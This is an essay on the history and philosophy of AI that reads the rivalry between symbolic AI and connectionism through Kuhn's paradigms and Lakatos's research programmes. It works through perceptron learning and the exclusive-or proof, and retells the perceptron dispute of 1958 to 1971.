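# Kuhn's paradigms and normal science applied to symbolic and connectionist AI

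## Kuhn's account of science and the two schools of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation or proving a theorem. Two schools have worked on it since the 1950s. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from search and from explicit symbols and rules, which people write down or derive by logic. Connectionism builds it from networks of simple units, which learn the strengths of their connections from examples. For much of this history, members of each school doubted that the other's approach would succeed. Deep learning, a form of connectionism that trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data, has dominated the field since the 2010s.

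Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gave the best-known general account of how a science develops. In Kuhn's account, a science begins with competing schools and then settles on a shared achievement, which he called a paradigm. Scientists then spend most of their time solving puzzles within the paradigm, work he called normal science, until persistent failures lead to a revolution and a new paradigm. The history of AI can be read this way, with half a century of rival schools followed by deep learning as the paradigm that brought normal science to the field. Whether that reading holds depends on what Kuhn's terms mean, and in everyday use "paradigm shift" can mean almost any change.

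### From rival schools to normal science

Until the end of the seventeenth century, students of light had no generally accepted view of what light is. Some thought it was particles given off by bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between the medium and something that leaves the eye. Each school emphasized the optical effects that its own theory explained best, and either explained the rest with ad hoc additions or left them for later. Writers on optics had no common beliefs to build on, so each started again from the foundations and argued with the other schools as much as he studied nature. Kuhn insists that they were scientists, though the sum of their work was "something less than science". Newton's *Opticks*, which taught that light consists of material corpuscles, gave the field its first nearly uniform paradigm.

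Electricity is the fuller example. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. One group took attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic effects, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Experimenters who started from conduction thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Some of them had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led in the mid-1740s to the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin explained how the jar worked, and in Kuhn's judgement nothing did more to win other electricians over to Franklin's theory. A paradigm has to look better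 than its competitors, but it never explains everything. Franklin's theory still could not account for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies.

After that, electricians stopped going back over fundamentals, built special equipment to study a few selected effects, and began to write short articles for each other instead of books for the educated public. The Abbé Nollet, the leading electrician on the Continent at mid-century, lived to see himself, in Franklin's words, the last of his sect except for one pupil. In Kuhn's account, most of the losing side usually converts, and the profession ignores the rest.

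People can share a paradigm in Kuhn's sense without agreeing on what the things they study ultimately are. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that electricity was two fluids, not one, and electricians disagreed about this for many years. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, and both sides went on using Franklin's theory. Chemists of the early nineteenth century shared the laws of combining weights while disagreeing, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Two AI researchers who disagree about whether a machine really understands a sentence may likewise be practicing the same normal science.

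For Kuhn, a new paradigm solves a few problems that people in the field regard as acute, but its appeal is mostly the promise of solving more. Much work remains, which he calls "mopping up." This work is normal science, and he divides its problems into three kinds.

- Finding significant facts: measuring more exactly, and in more cases, the quantities that the paradigm has made important, such as the positions of stars, the wavelengths of light or the boiling points of liquids.
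- Matching facts to theory: a theory touches observation directly in few places, and making a new point of contact can take great ingenuity. Atwood's machine, which gave the first unequivocal demonstration of Newton's second law, came almost a century after the *Principia*.
- Articulating the theory: fixing its constants, finding its quantitative laws and working out how it applies to neighbouring effects. Newton could solve his own problems without knowing the strength of gravity between two unit masses; Cavendish measured it in the 1790s, and others have refined the figure ever since.

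Kuhn compares the problems of normal science to jigsaws and crosswords, because people who take up a puzzle expect it to have a solution and accept rules about what counts as one. A cure for cancer matters far more than a jigsaw, but it may not exist, so Kuhn does not count the search for it as a puzzle. A child who scatters jigsaw pieces on a table may produce a better picture than the one on the box, but has not solved the jigsaw. Scientists also keep to rules, and while a paradigm holds, people blame failures on the scientist rather than the theory. For sixty years after Newton's first computation, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point where it comes nearest the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. Some proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity, but few took them seriously, and in 1750 Clairaut showed that the mathematics had been wrong and the law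 could stand.

### Crisis, incommensurability and loss

An anomaly is a result that violates the expectations set by the paradigm and resists its followers' normal methods. Most anomalies do not threaten the paradigm. Astronomers knew for a long time that Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory required, but nobody seriously doubted the theory because of it. An anomaly may lead to a crisis if it touches a fundamental part of the theory or blocks an application that people urgently want. For Copernicus, that application was the calendar, and the crisis was made worse by how long astronomers had struggled with Ptolemy's system.

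The usual symptom of a crisis is that versions of the theory multiply. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance supposed to leave a body as it burned. But metals gain weight when roasted, so some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the theory as there were chemists studying gases. Kuhn describes three ways a crisis can end. Normal methods may solve the problem, the community may leave it for a later generation, or a new candidate for paradigm may appear and scientists may fight over whether to accept it. Scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it, so even a long list of a theory's failures is not enough to make them abandon it.

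Kuhn softened this in his 1969 Postscript to the second edition. He wrote that a crisis usually, but not always, precedes a revolution, and that one specialty can cause a crisis in another by developing an instrument or a law.

During a revolution the two sides argue at cross-purposes, which Kuhn calls incommensurability, the lack of a common measure. They disagree about which problems a theory should solve. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his dynamics because it didn't explain the cause of gravity, which they thought a theory of motion should do. The two sides also use the same words with different meanings. Those who called Copernicus mad for moving the earth meant by "earth", among other things, the body that stays still. Kuhn adds that the rivals in some sense work in different worlds, and admits that he cannot explain that sense further. In 1969 he denied that any of this made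 theory choice irrational. Each side can learn to translate the other's language, and there are good reasons for changing one's mind, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but there is no procedure for weighing those reasons the same way for everyone.

Scientists can also lose explanations in a revolution. Phlogiston chemists explained why metals are so much alike by saying that they all contained phlogiston. Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain the similarity, and for much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count this against it. Philosophers later used the term Kuhn loss for a problem that the old paradigm could solve and that scientists working in the new one cannot solve or no longer try to. Such losses can be temporary. Twentieth-century chemists returned with success to explaining the qualities of substances, and Einstein returned to the cause of gravity. Kuhn also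 thought that scientists will accept a new paradigm only if it seems likely to preserve a large part of its predecessors' ability to solve problems.

### What the Postscript changed

Margaret Masterman, a pioneer of natural language processing, counted at least twenty-one senses of the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn replied that most of the differences were stylistic and that two senses remained. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, which he proposed calling a disciplinary matrix. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a concrete solved problem on which the community models further work. According to Kindi's *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kuhn later seems to have regarded the wide sense as a mistake, without explaining why. Both senses are useful for judging AI if they are kept separate, because a field may share an exemplar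 and little else.

Kuhn describes four parts of the matrix but does not claim that the list is complete. *Symbolic generalizations* are formulas that members use without dispute, such as *f* = *ma*, or statements in words, such as "action equals reaction". *Models* are shared pictures and analogies, such as the idea that gas molecules behave like tiny billiard balls. *Values* include accuracy and consistency, and people who share them can still apply them differently. For example, Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected it to be resolved. The fourth part is the stock of *exemplars*.

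Kuhn's term "symbolic generalizations" refers to any formulas that a community accepts, and is unrelated to symbolic AI. The equation a connectionist uses to adjust the connection strengths in a network is as much an example as a rule of logic.

Kuhn thought exemplars were the part of his account that readers understood least. He argued that *f* = *ma* is more a sketch of a law than a law. For a falling body it becomes *mg* = *m*(d²*s*/d*t*²), for a pendulum *mg* sin *θ* = −*ml*(d²*θ*/d*t*²), and for a gyroscope it takes a form a beginner would hardly recognise. Students often report that they have understood a chapter perfectly but cannot do the problems at the end. They get past this by seeing that a new problem is like one they have already solved. Research can advance in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down one slope and up another as like a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid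 pendulum as a set of Galileo's point pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli found a way to see water flowing from a hole as like Huygens's pendulum. Kuhn held that no set of rules can replace this ability, but he thought it could be analysed and was trying out a computer program to study it.

Kuhn had written as if schools in a field's early period had no paradigm. In the Postscript, he also conceded that these schools have the same sorts of shared elements as any other scientific community. What changes as a field matures is the kind of paradigm it has. A mature paradigm picks out challenging puzzles, gives clues to their solution and assures a clever practitioner of success. Asking whether AI "had a paradigm" in, say, 1975 therefore cannot settle the case of AI, because a school may carry on something close to normal science while the field around it has no exemplar in common.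 "Pre-paradigm" describes the field as a whole and leaves open how orderly the work was inside each school.

Applying Kuhn's account to AI requires deciding who counts as the field. Kuhn advised historians to identify a community first and then look for its paradigm. He had in mind groups of perhaps a hundred specialists, and thought that a revolution might involve fewer than twenty-five people. Researchers in speech, vision and theorem proving all belong to AI, but they may form separate communities with separate histories.

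A school that loses a contest may also survive as a neighbouring specialty with its own problems, a possibility that became prominent only in Kuhn's late work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* describes him as moving, towards the end of his career, from a historical philosophy of science to an evolutionary one. In the Postscript, Kuhn had already described a family tree of specialties growing out of common origins, and his 1990 lecture, *The Road since Structure*, made this branching central. He argued that there are usually more specialties after a revolution than before, because a new one has split off from the parent field or grown up where two fields overlap. Differences of language help to keep specialties apart, much as barriers to breeding keep species apart.

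### One small task, solved both ways

To build a spam filter, a programmer of the symbolic school writes down what she knows about spam as rules. She might start with a rule that moves a message to the spam folder if it contains the word "prize" and its sender is not in the address book. When advertisers start writing "pr1ze", she adds a rule for that. When the filter catches a legitimate message, she can find the rule responsible, read it and fix it. Larger symbolic systems chain rules, so that the conclusion of one becomes a condition of the next, and search the possible chains for one that reaches an answer.

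A connectionist sets up a unit with two inputs instead of writing a rule about prizes. The first input is 1 if the message contains "prize" and otherwise 0, and the second is 1 if the sender is in the address book and otherwise 0. The unit multiplies each input by a number, its weight, and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, it marks the message as spam. Both weights start at 0. She then runs the unit on messages that somebody has already sorted. If the unit misses a piece of spam, the program adds 1 to the weight of every input that was 1. If the unit marks an ordinary message as spam, the program subtracts 1 from the weight of every input that was 1.

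| Message | "Prize" | Known sender | Total | Verdict | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers a prize (spam) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary, wrong | +1, 0 |
| A friend writes about a school prize (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Spam, wrong | 0, −1 |
| The stranger's message again | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ordinary, wrong | +1, −1 |
| The friend's message again | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ordinary, right | +1, −1 |
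| The stranger's message again | 1 | 0 | 1 | Spam, right | +1, −1 |

With weights of +1 and −1, the unit now sorts every combination of the two inputs as the written rule does. The two programs differ in where their knowledge came from and how one changes it. It is easy to work out the rule from two weights, but large modern networks have billions of weights in many layers, and nobody can work out their rules just by looking.

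Programs can also learn from data without a neural network. Statistical learning fits probabilistic or other mathematical models to data. Suppose that "prize" turns up in 40 of every 100 spam messages and in 2 of every 100 ordinary ones. Finding the word in a new message then multiplies the odds that it is spam by twenty, and a program can combine such figures for many words. Like connectionism, statistical learning relies on examples, and people often count the two as one camp. That blurs the history, because statistical methods sometimes prevailed over hand-written rules while neural networks were out of favour.

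The toy case also shows how the two schools can talk past each other. A law office must never lose a message from the court. One hand-written rule guarantees this, whereas a network needs many examples and still provides no guarantee. A large mail provider faces advertisers who change their wording every week. It can retrain a network overnight, whereas hand-written rules pile up until nobody remembers why many of them are there. Each school does well by the standard it would have chosen for itself, and Kuhn thought this happened regularly in debates between paradigms.

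The two schools may not be paradigms in Kuhn's sense. Programmers use the word for styles of programming language, such as object-oriented and functional, but Michaelson (2020) argues that they should not, because these styles coexist for decades instead of replacing one another as Kuhn's paradigms do. All full-strength programming languages can also express the same computations, those of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Michaelson therefore regards the styles as traditions within a single computer-science paradigm, just as Kuhn allowed several traditions of physics and chemistry to share quantum mechanics.

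The same argument applies only partly to AI. Rules and networks run on the same machines and, as in the mailbox example, can compute the same function. But the schools disagreed about which method would get a machine to see or converse within a working lifetime, and that question remains open even if both methods could in principle produce the same behaviour. Michaelson is also stricter about coexistence than the Postscript, in which competing schools are rare in developed sciences but do occur.

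### The objection that AI is engineering

Another objection, which Kuhn's own text supports, is that he wrote about sciences, whereas AI researchers build things. He groups technology with medicine and law as fields that exist mainly to meet an external social need, and for that reason he does not treat their journals and societies as signs of a first paradigm. He writes that scientists can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, whereas engineers must take on urgent problems with whatever tools are available. Scientists, in his account, also work only for an audience of colleagues. An AI laboratory with customers, investors and military sponsors hardly fits that description.

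Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) that there can be a science of artificial things alongside the science of nature. He described an artificial thing as a meeting point between an inner environment, its own materials and organisation, and an outer environment, the surroundings in which it has to work. Researchers can study how well the inner environment suits the outer one, whoever made the thing. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell called computer science an empirical discipline in which each new machine or program is an experiment. People who build a program often do not know what it will do until they run it, and this has become more common as programs have grown.

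Simon's argument shows that AI can be an inquiry, but not that AI researchers behave like Kuhn's scientists. Answering that second question requires looking at how communities of engineers behave, as the historian Edward Constant did in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). Constant described engineers who shared a tradition of practice, improved it in small steps and occasionally gave it up, sometimes before it had failed. Around 1930, aerodynamic theory gave a few of them reason to expect that propellers would fail at speeds aircraft had not yet reached. They began work on jet engines while piston engines were still improving, and Constant called their motive a presumptive anomaly. In 1969 Kuhn said that he would not like to discourage attempts to extend his view to other fields, and he called for comparative study of their communities.

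The reply seems good enough to let the inquiry go ahead, with one reservation. Engineers can win an argument by selling a product, which Franklin could not do. If one school of AI wins, its rivals may have been persuaded by its solutions to problems that both sides cared about, or they may only have lost their funding and students. These two outcomes look alike from a distance, but Kuhn's account fits persuasion much better.

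### Lakatos and competition without end

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion. In a 1970 essay, he proposed studying science in terms of research programmes, each a series of theories with a common *hard core*. Supporters do not give up the core, but they revise a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions around it whenever predictions fail. A programme is progressive while its revisions lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only explain away failures after the fact. A plausible hard core for symbolic AI is that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols by explicit rules, and one for connectionist AI is that intelligence arises from adjusting the connections among many simple units.

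Lakatos expected several programmes to run side by side for decades and thought this healthy. He also believed that a programme could recover from a long decline. One of his examples is William Prout's 1815 proposal that the atomic weights of the elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight, about 35.5, remained a counterexample for the rest of the century, and Prout's followers blamed impure samples. Then physicists discovered isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. Natural chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two, each with a weight close to a whole number.

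The weakness of Lakatos's account is that it sets no time limit. It allows people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they are honest about its record, and Paul Feyerabend objected that such a standard rules nothing out. Kuhn's account is firmer, since the competition in a mature science should end and the losers should drop out of the profession. The length of a dispute cannot decide between the two accounts, because Kuhn's also allows for long ones. He notes that Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death. It is more useful to look at what the rivals did during the dispute and whether the losers' ideas came back.

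### Six questions to put to an episode

Six questions turn these accounts into something one can check against the record of a particular dispute in AI.

1. Is there a shared exemplar? This has to be a concrete solved problem that people across the field copy, as electricians copied Franklin's treatment of the Leyden jar. If only one school copies it, it is an exemplar for that school and no more.

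2. Do researchers still argue over foundations? Arguments that leave everybody's daily work as it was, like the one over Symmer's two fluids, do not count for much. Arguments over which problems are worth working on do.

3. Do the rivals share standards of success? Where they accept the same test, one side can lose by its own lights. Where they do not, each can go on claiming victory.

4. Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions? Signs of this are problems narrow enough for a single article, agreed limits on what counts as an answer, and confidence that only lack of skill or effort stands in the way.

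5. How do researchers treat failures? In normal science they blame the person or the details, or put the matter aside. In a crisis they start to blame the approach, and versions of it multiply. Between rival schools, one side's unfinished puzzle is the other side's refutation.

6. What became of the losing side? Kuhn's book of 1962 leads one to expect conversion and then silence, with perhaps some problems that nobody works on any more. Lakatos would expect a minority that keeps going and may return. On Kuhn's later view the losers may turn up in a specialty of their own, still solving problems that the winners have stopped asking about.

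## The perceptron dispute, 1958 to 1971

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his sponsor, the US Office of Naval Research, held a press demonstration in Washington. A computer simulated a network that Rosenblatt called a perceptron. The network received pictures of squares placed at random on the left or right of a field, and after training it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

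Several laboratories took up these machines in the next few years, but by 1971 hardly anyone in AI still worked on them. The usual story is that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two mathematicians of the symbolic school, had proved that the approach could not work. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, argues that the proofs did not decide the matter. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what a perceptron could and could not do.

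### How a perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's group built its first machine, the Mark 1, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Its "retina" was a square grid of 400 light sensors. Fixed wires, laid largely at random, ran from the sensors to 512 association units. Each association unit could take signals from up to 40 sensors and switched on if those signals were strong enough. The association units connected to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only this last set of connections could change, and each was adjusted by its own electric motor.

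A response unit works like the spam filter in the previous section, except that its total has to reach a threshold *θ* before it fires. Write *vᵢ* = 1 if association unit *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and *wᵢ* for the weight of its connection. The output *o* is then 1 if Σ*wᵢvᵢ* ≥ *θ*, and otherwise 0. After each picture the trainer compares *o* with the right answer *t* and changes every weight by

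Δ*wᵢ* = *η*(*t* − *o*)*vᵢ*

where *η* is a step size between 0 and 1. As with the spam filter, whose step size was 1, the weights change only after a mistake, and only on connections that were active.

Suppose a response unit has three connections with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.3. It should fire for squares on the right. A square on the right switches on the first and third association units, so the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is below the threshold, and the unit does not fire. The first weight rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.3 to 0.5. The third rises to 0.4, and the second stays at 0.5 because its association unit was off. The same picture now gives a total of 0.9, and the unit fires.

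In 1960 Rosenblatt published a theorem about the rule. If some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every picture, and every picture keeps coming back, the rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights. Minsky later said that he had not believed this at first and admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem applies only where suitable weights exist, and for many tasks they do not. Rosenblatt repeatedly pointed out another weakness in print. The Mark 1 sorted pictures by how far they overlapped on the retina and not by their shape, so a square in a new place that lit none of the same sensors had nothing in common with the squares used in training.

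### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

The simplest task for which no suitable weights exist is exclusive-or, where a unit with two inputs should fire if exactly one is on. Each of the four input combinations puts a condition on the two weights and the threshold, and no values satisfy all four conditions.

| First input | Second input | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < *θ* |
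| 1 | 0 | 1 | *w₁* ≥ *θ* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *w₂* ≥ *θ* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *w₁* + *w₂* < *θ* |

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w₁* + *w₂* ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is greater than *θ*, so *w₁* + *w₂* must be greater than *θ*, but the last condition requires it to be smaller. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only if both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The two direct connections from the inputs have weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. A single active input gives a total of 1, so the output unit fires, while two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it does not.

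Connectionists knew all this long before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of networks with one layer of adjustable connections, and recommended more layers. But connectionists lacked a way to train networks with more layers. Rosenblatt's rule needs a right answer *t* for each unit it adjusts, and the trainer knows the right answer for the output but not for the units in between.

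The result is also narrower than its reputation suggests. The Mark 1 was more than a single threshold unit. An association unit wired to two sensors could serve as the extra unit, so a perceptron of Rosenblatt's design can compute the exclusive-or of two points on its retina. Minsky and Papert asked what happens when the retina grows.

### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Minsky and Papert ran a symbolic AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Perceptrons* (1969) they studied networks with one layer of adjustable connections and asked how many sensors an association unit has to be connected to, a number they called the order of the perceptron. They thought such a machine was interesting only if it made its decision by combining many small, local observations. If a single association unit needs input from the whole picture, working in parallel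 has no advantage.

One of the tasks Minsky and Papert studied was parity, deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd. With two sensors, this is exclusive-or. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every sensor, however large the retina is. The Mark 1 had 400 sensors and at most 40 connections to each association unit, so it could not have learned parity for its full retina.

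Another was connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece. Their proof used four long figures that differ only at their two ends. The first figure is in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins them, but redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. Suppose that no association unit receives signals from both ends. Let *S* be the response unit's total for the first figure, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which redrawing the left and the right end change it. To classify all four figures correctly, the unit must satisfy *S* < *θ*, *S* + *a* ≥ *θ*, *S* + *b* ≥ *θ* and *S* + *a* + *b* < *θ*. The first three conditions make *a* and *b* positive. The last condition then fails, because *S* + *a* + *b* is greater than *S* + *a*, which already reaches the threshold. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the ends of a figure in place of the two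 inputs.

Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer, working one step at a time, can answer both questions with a short program and very little memory. This comparison made the theorems seem to favor symbolic AI over connectionism.

About networks with more layers they proved nothing of the kind. In a short passage near the end they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called it an important research problem to confirm or reject this, and allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem. (Connectionists won a wide audience in 1986 with backpropagation, a method for training several layers.)

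David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970 and replied that people cannot see parity or connectedness either. The book's cover carried two patterns, one connected and one not, and hardly anyone can tell by looking which is which. Rosenblatt wanted to model human perception, so a machine that failed where people fail was not a problem for him. Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had built similar machines, told Olazaran that the theorems were good mathematics but mostly irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied.

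According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, almost everyone in AI assumed that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* had put an end to neural networks, and only a few people took up the research problem it had left open. Minsky told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969, and that "our book put a stop to those".

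### Three symbolic programmes and one patron

The symbolic school, which gained from the dispute, was divided. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, wanted programs that solve problems as people do. Their Logic Theorist of 1956 proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* by using rules of thumb to choose promising steps. John McCarthy thought the core of intelligence was reasoning by consistent rules of logic, and he invented LISP, a programming language that made symbolic expressions easy to manipulate. Minsky expected intelligence to come from many limited modules, each dealing with its own kind of problem.

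McCarthy and Minsky were close colleagues at MIT at first, but their ideas diverged, and McCarthy left to found his own laboratory at Stanford. In interviews quoted in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), McCarthy regretted that the leaders had "separate empires" and seldom talked to each other. Minsky said of McCarthy's programme that it would be nice if it won, "but he can't". They had no agreed way to find out. Laboratories differed on whether a good theory should resemble the mind, resemble the brain or be mathematically clean. Koch and Peterson call the field in this period a protoscience.

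The main sponsor of symbolic AI, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), did not ask which research group was doing better, as sponsors in most sciences eventually do when they divide a budget. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 under J. C. R. Licklider, whose motto was "Fund people, not projects!" It gave $2.3 million a year to Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), about a third of that money went to AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie and Stanford also became favoured centres. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon, recalled that the leading researchers would spend a few days in a room with ARPA's staff and help them plan the next year or two. He also recalled outsiders complaining that there was an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky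 were in.

The founders already disagreed when they met at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, before ARPA funded their laboratories. Because ARPA then gave each laboratory steady money and there was no common test, nobody had to win an argument to keep their funding. Rosenblatt lacked this protection, since his money came mainly from the Office of Naval Research, which made small grants.

Proponents of symbolic AI accused Rosenblatt of extravagant claims, and he once wrote that his machine was the first capable of original ideas. But Simon and Newell predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. According to Technology's Stories, promises like theirs helped persuade ARPA to fund AI at unprecedented levels. Both schools exaggerated, so exaggeration cannot explain why only one of them lost its funding.

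### Did the proofs end the research?

Besides Rosenblatt's, the United States had two large connectionist projects, Widrow's at Stanford University and one under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). Both groups gave up neural networks around 1965 or 1966, at least three years before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book's publication cannot have caused them to stop. Minsky had been making some of the same criticisms in print since 1961, and drafts of the book were circulating from about 1965, so his arguments may have reached them earlier. But the researchers themselves remembered a problem they could not solve. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks of several layers and never succeeded. Nils Nilsson and Rosen, of the SRI group, told Olazaran much the same.

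Olazaran's own explanation is sociological. He argues that the evidence in a scientific controversy can always be read in more than one way, and that the controversy closes when one side has enough allies and resources that the other can no longer answer it effectively. For the critics of perceptrons, these allies and resources were ARPA, the rising reputation of symbolic AI, and the digital computer, which suited step-by-step programs much better than networks. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran added that the official history, in which the proofs had shown that the approach must be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's need for legitimacy.

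Part of this conclusion is built into his method. He assumes that a controversy decides which side is technically superior, so technical superiority cannot explain the outcome. A study that begins from this principle could not have found that the proofs settled the dispute, even if they had. His evidence, judged separately, supports a more limited claim. Three capable groups failed to train several layers of a network, and nobody on either side denied it. This was a good technical reason for discouragement, but it did not prove that the task was impossible. Whether the failures led to the conclusion that nobody should try depended on who could afford to continue.

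Rosenblatt had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, although the Navy found ways to work with him. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funds at the Office of Naval Research, said that Rosenblatt never attracted large sums because he was not offering practical results. Marshall Yovits, who had paid for the early work, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless at the time. These funding decisions were judgements about the research as well as exercises of power. The Mansfield Amendment to the defence budget for 1970 then restricted military research money to work of direct military relevance. Richard O'Brien, the head of Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said that grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in July 1971, on his forty-third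 birthday.

Seventeen years later, Papert (1988) gave his own version in *One AI or Many?*, which tells the history as a fairy tale. An artificial sister, jealous of the riches of "Lord DARPA" (ARPA's later name), sends two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, to kill her natural sister, Snow White. Papert admits to "some hostility" and says that he and Minsky were partly driven by seeing money and effort go into misleading applications, but he denies that they meant to kill the whole approach. He says that more than half of the book consists of findings in favour of perceptrons, and that its purpose was to learn which tasks suit which machine. He blames the reception on AI's "universalism", the belief that one kind of mechanism must account for all intelligence. Readers who believed this took a proof that networks were bad at some tasks to mean that they were bad altogether.

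There are reasons to discount Papert's 1988 account. Neural networks were back in fashion by then, and, as Olazaran points out, Papert had an interest in distancing himself from their earlier rejection. *Perceptrons* itself had dismissed most of the writing on the subject as "without scientific value", and Minsky's boast of 1981 dates from before the revival. Still, Papert and Olazaran agree that readers took the book to have proved much more than it did. Money does not explain why the schools fought when they could have divided the work, with networks for recognising patterns and programs for reasoning. Papert's remark about universalism explains it, since each school expected its own mechanism to cover everything.

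Papert also rejects the excuse that the computers of the time were too weak. He says the influential network demonstrations of the 1980s ran on small computers and could have been done "in 1970 with ease". If so, a few more people working on the problem in the 1970s might have made a difference.

### The six questions

1. *Is there a shared exemplar?* Only within each school. The SRI group began building a network after Rosenblatt visited and talked them into it, and Rosenblatt's learning rule was a solved problem that other connectionists could build on. Symbolic researchers had the Logic Theorist and its successors. They also came to share LISP, but a programming language is a tool and not a solved problem.

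2. *Do researchers still argue over foundations?* Yes, and the arguments affected what people did each day. Rosenblatt objected to the symbolic habit of first describing a piece of behaviour exactly and then designing a program to produce it. He wanted to build a system and find out what it could come to do. In 1963 Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, the leading collection of early AI papers, on the ground that progress there was "barely discernible".

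3. *Do the rivals share standards of success?* Hardly. Connectionists were proudest of the fact that their machines learned. Minsky wrote in 1968 that he and his colleagues had agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge until they better understood how to represent and use it, which removed learning from the contest. Parity counted against perceptrons if the aim was a capable machine, and in their favour if the aim was a model of human sight.

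4. *Does the work consist of puzzles that people expect to have solutions?* Inside the connectionist school it did, for a time. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems and described the first twelve as "mopping-up" operations, the phrase Kuhn used for normal science in the same year. He reserved his pessimism for two others, separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. Training the earlier layers of a network was fourth on the list, among the mopping-up. It was the problem that defeated all three groups.

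5. *How do researchers treat failures?* They excused their own and made the most of the other side's. Dreyfus and Dreyfus note that critics raised the same objection to both schools, that their methods worked on easy problems and would become hopelessly expensive on harder ones. Minsky and Papert said it of perceptrons in 1969. Three years later James Lighthill said it of programs like Simon's and Minsky's.

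6. *What became of the losing side?* The SRI group converted. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky, to teach it LISP, and built a robot called Shakey with ARPA's money. Widrow took his learning rule into signal processing, where others used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines, an early case of the separate specialty that Kuhn described in his later work. Rosenblatt carried on almost alone with a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see, hear and speak. A few others, among them Stephen Grossberg, kept working on networks through the 1970s, as Lakatos would have expected.

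Most of these answers fit Kuhn's picture of a field before its first paradigm. The main objection is that symbolic researchers already ran the field. The sociologist James Fleck, whose work Olazaran draws on, found that ARPA supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding for ten years from 1964, and concluded that the paradigmatic structure of AI was essentially complete by the early 1960s. Computers were concentrated in the same few laboratories, and the SRI group did not get one for its simulations until 1964. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, symbolic researchers had undisputed control of the graduate programmes and journals by 1970. In 1973 the field's main conference decided to stop accepting papers on pattern recognition.

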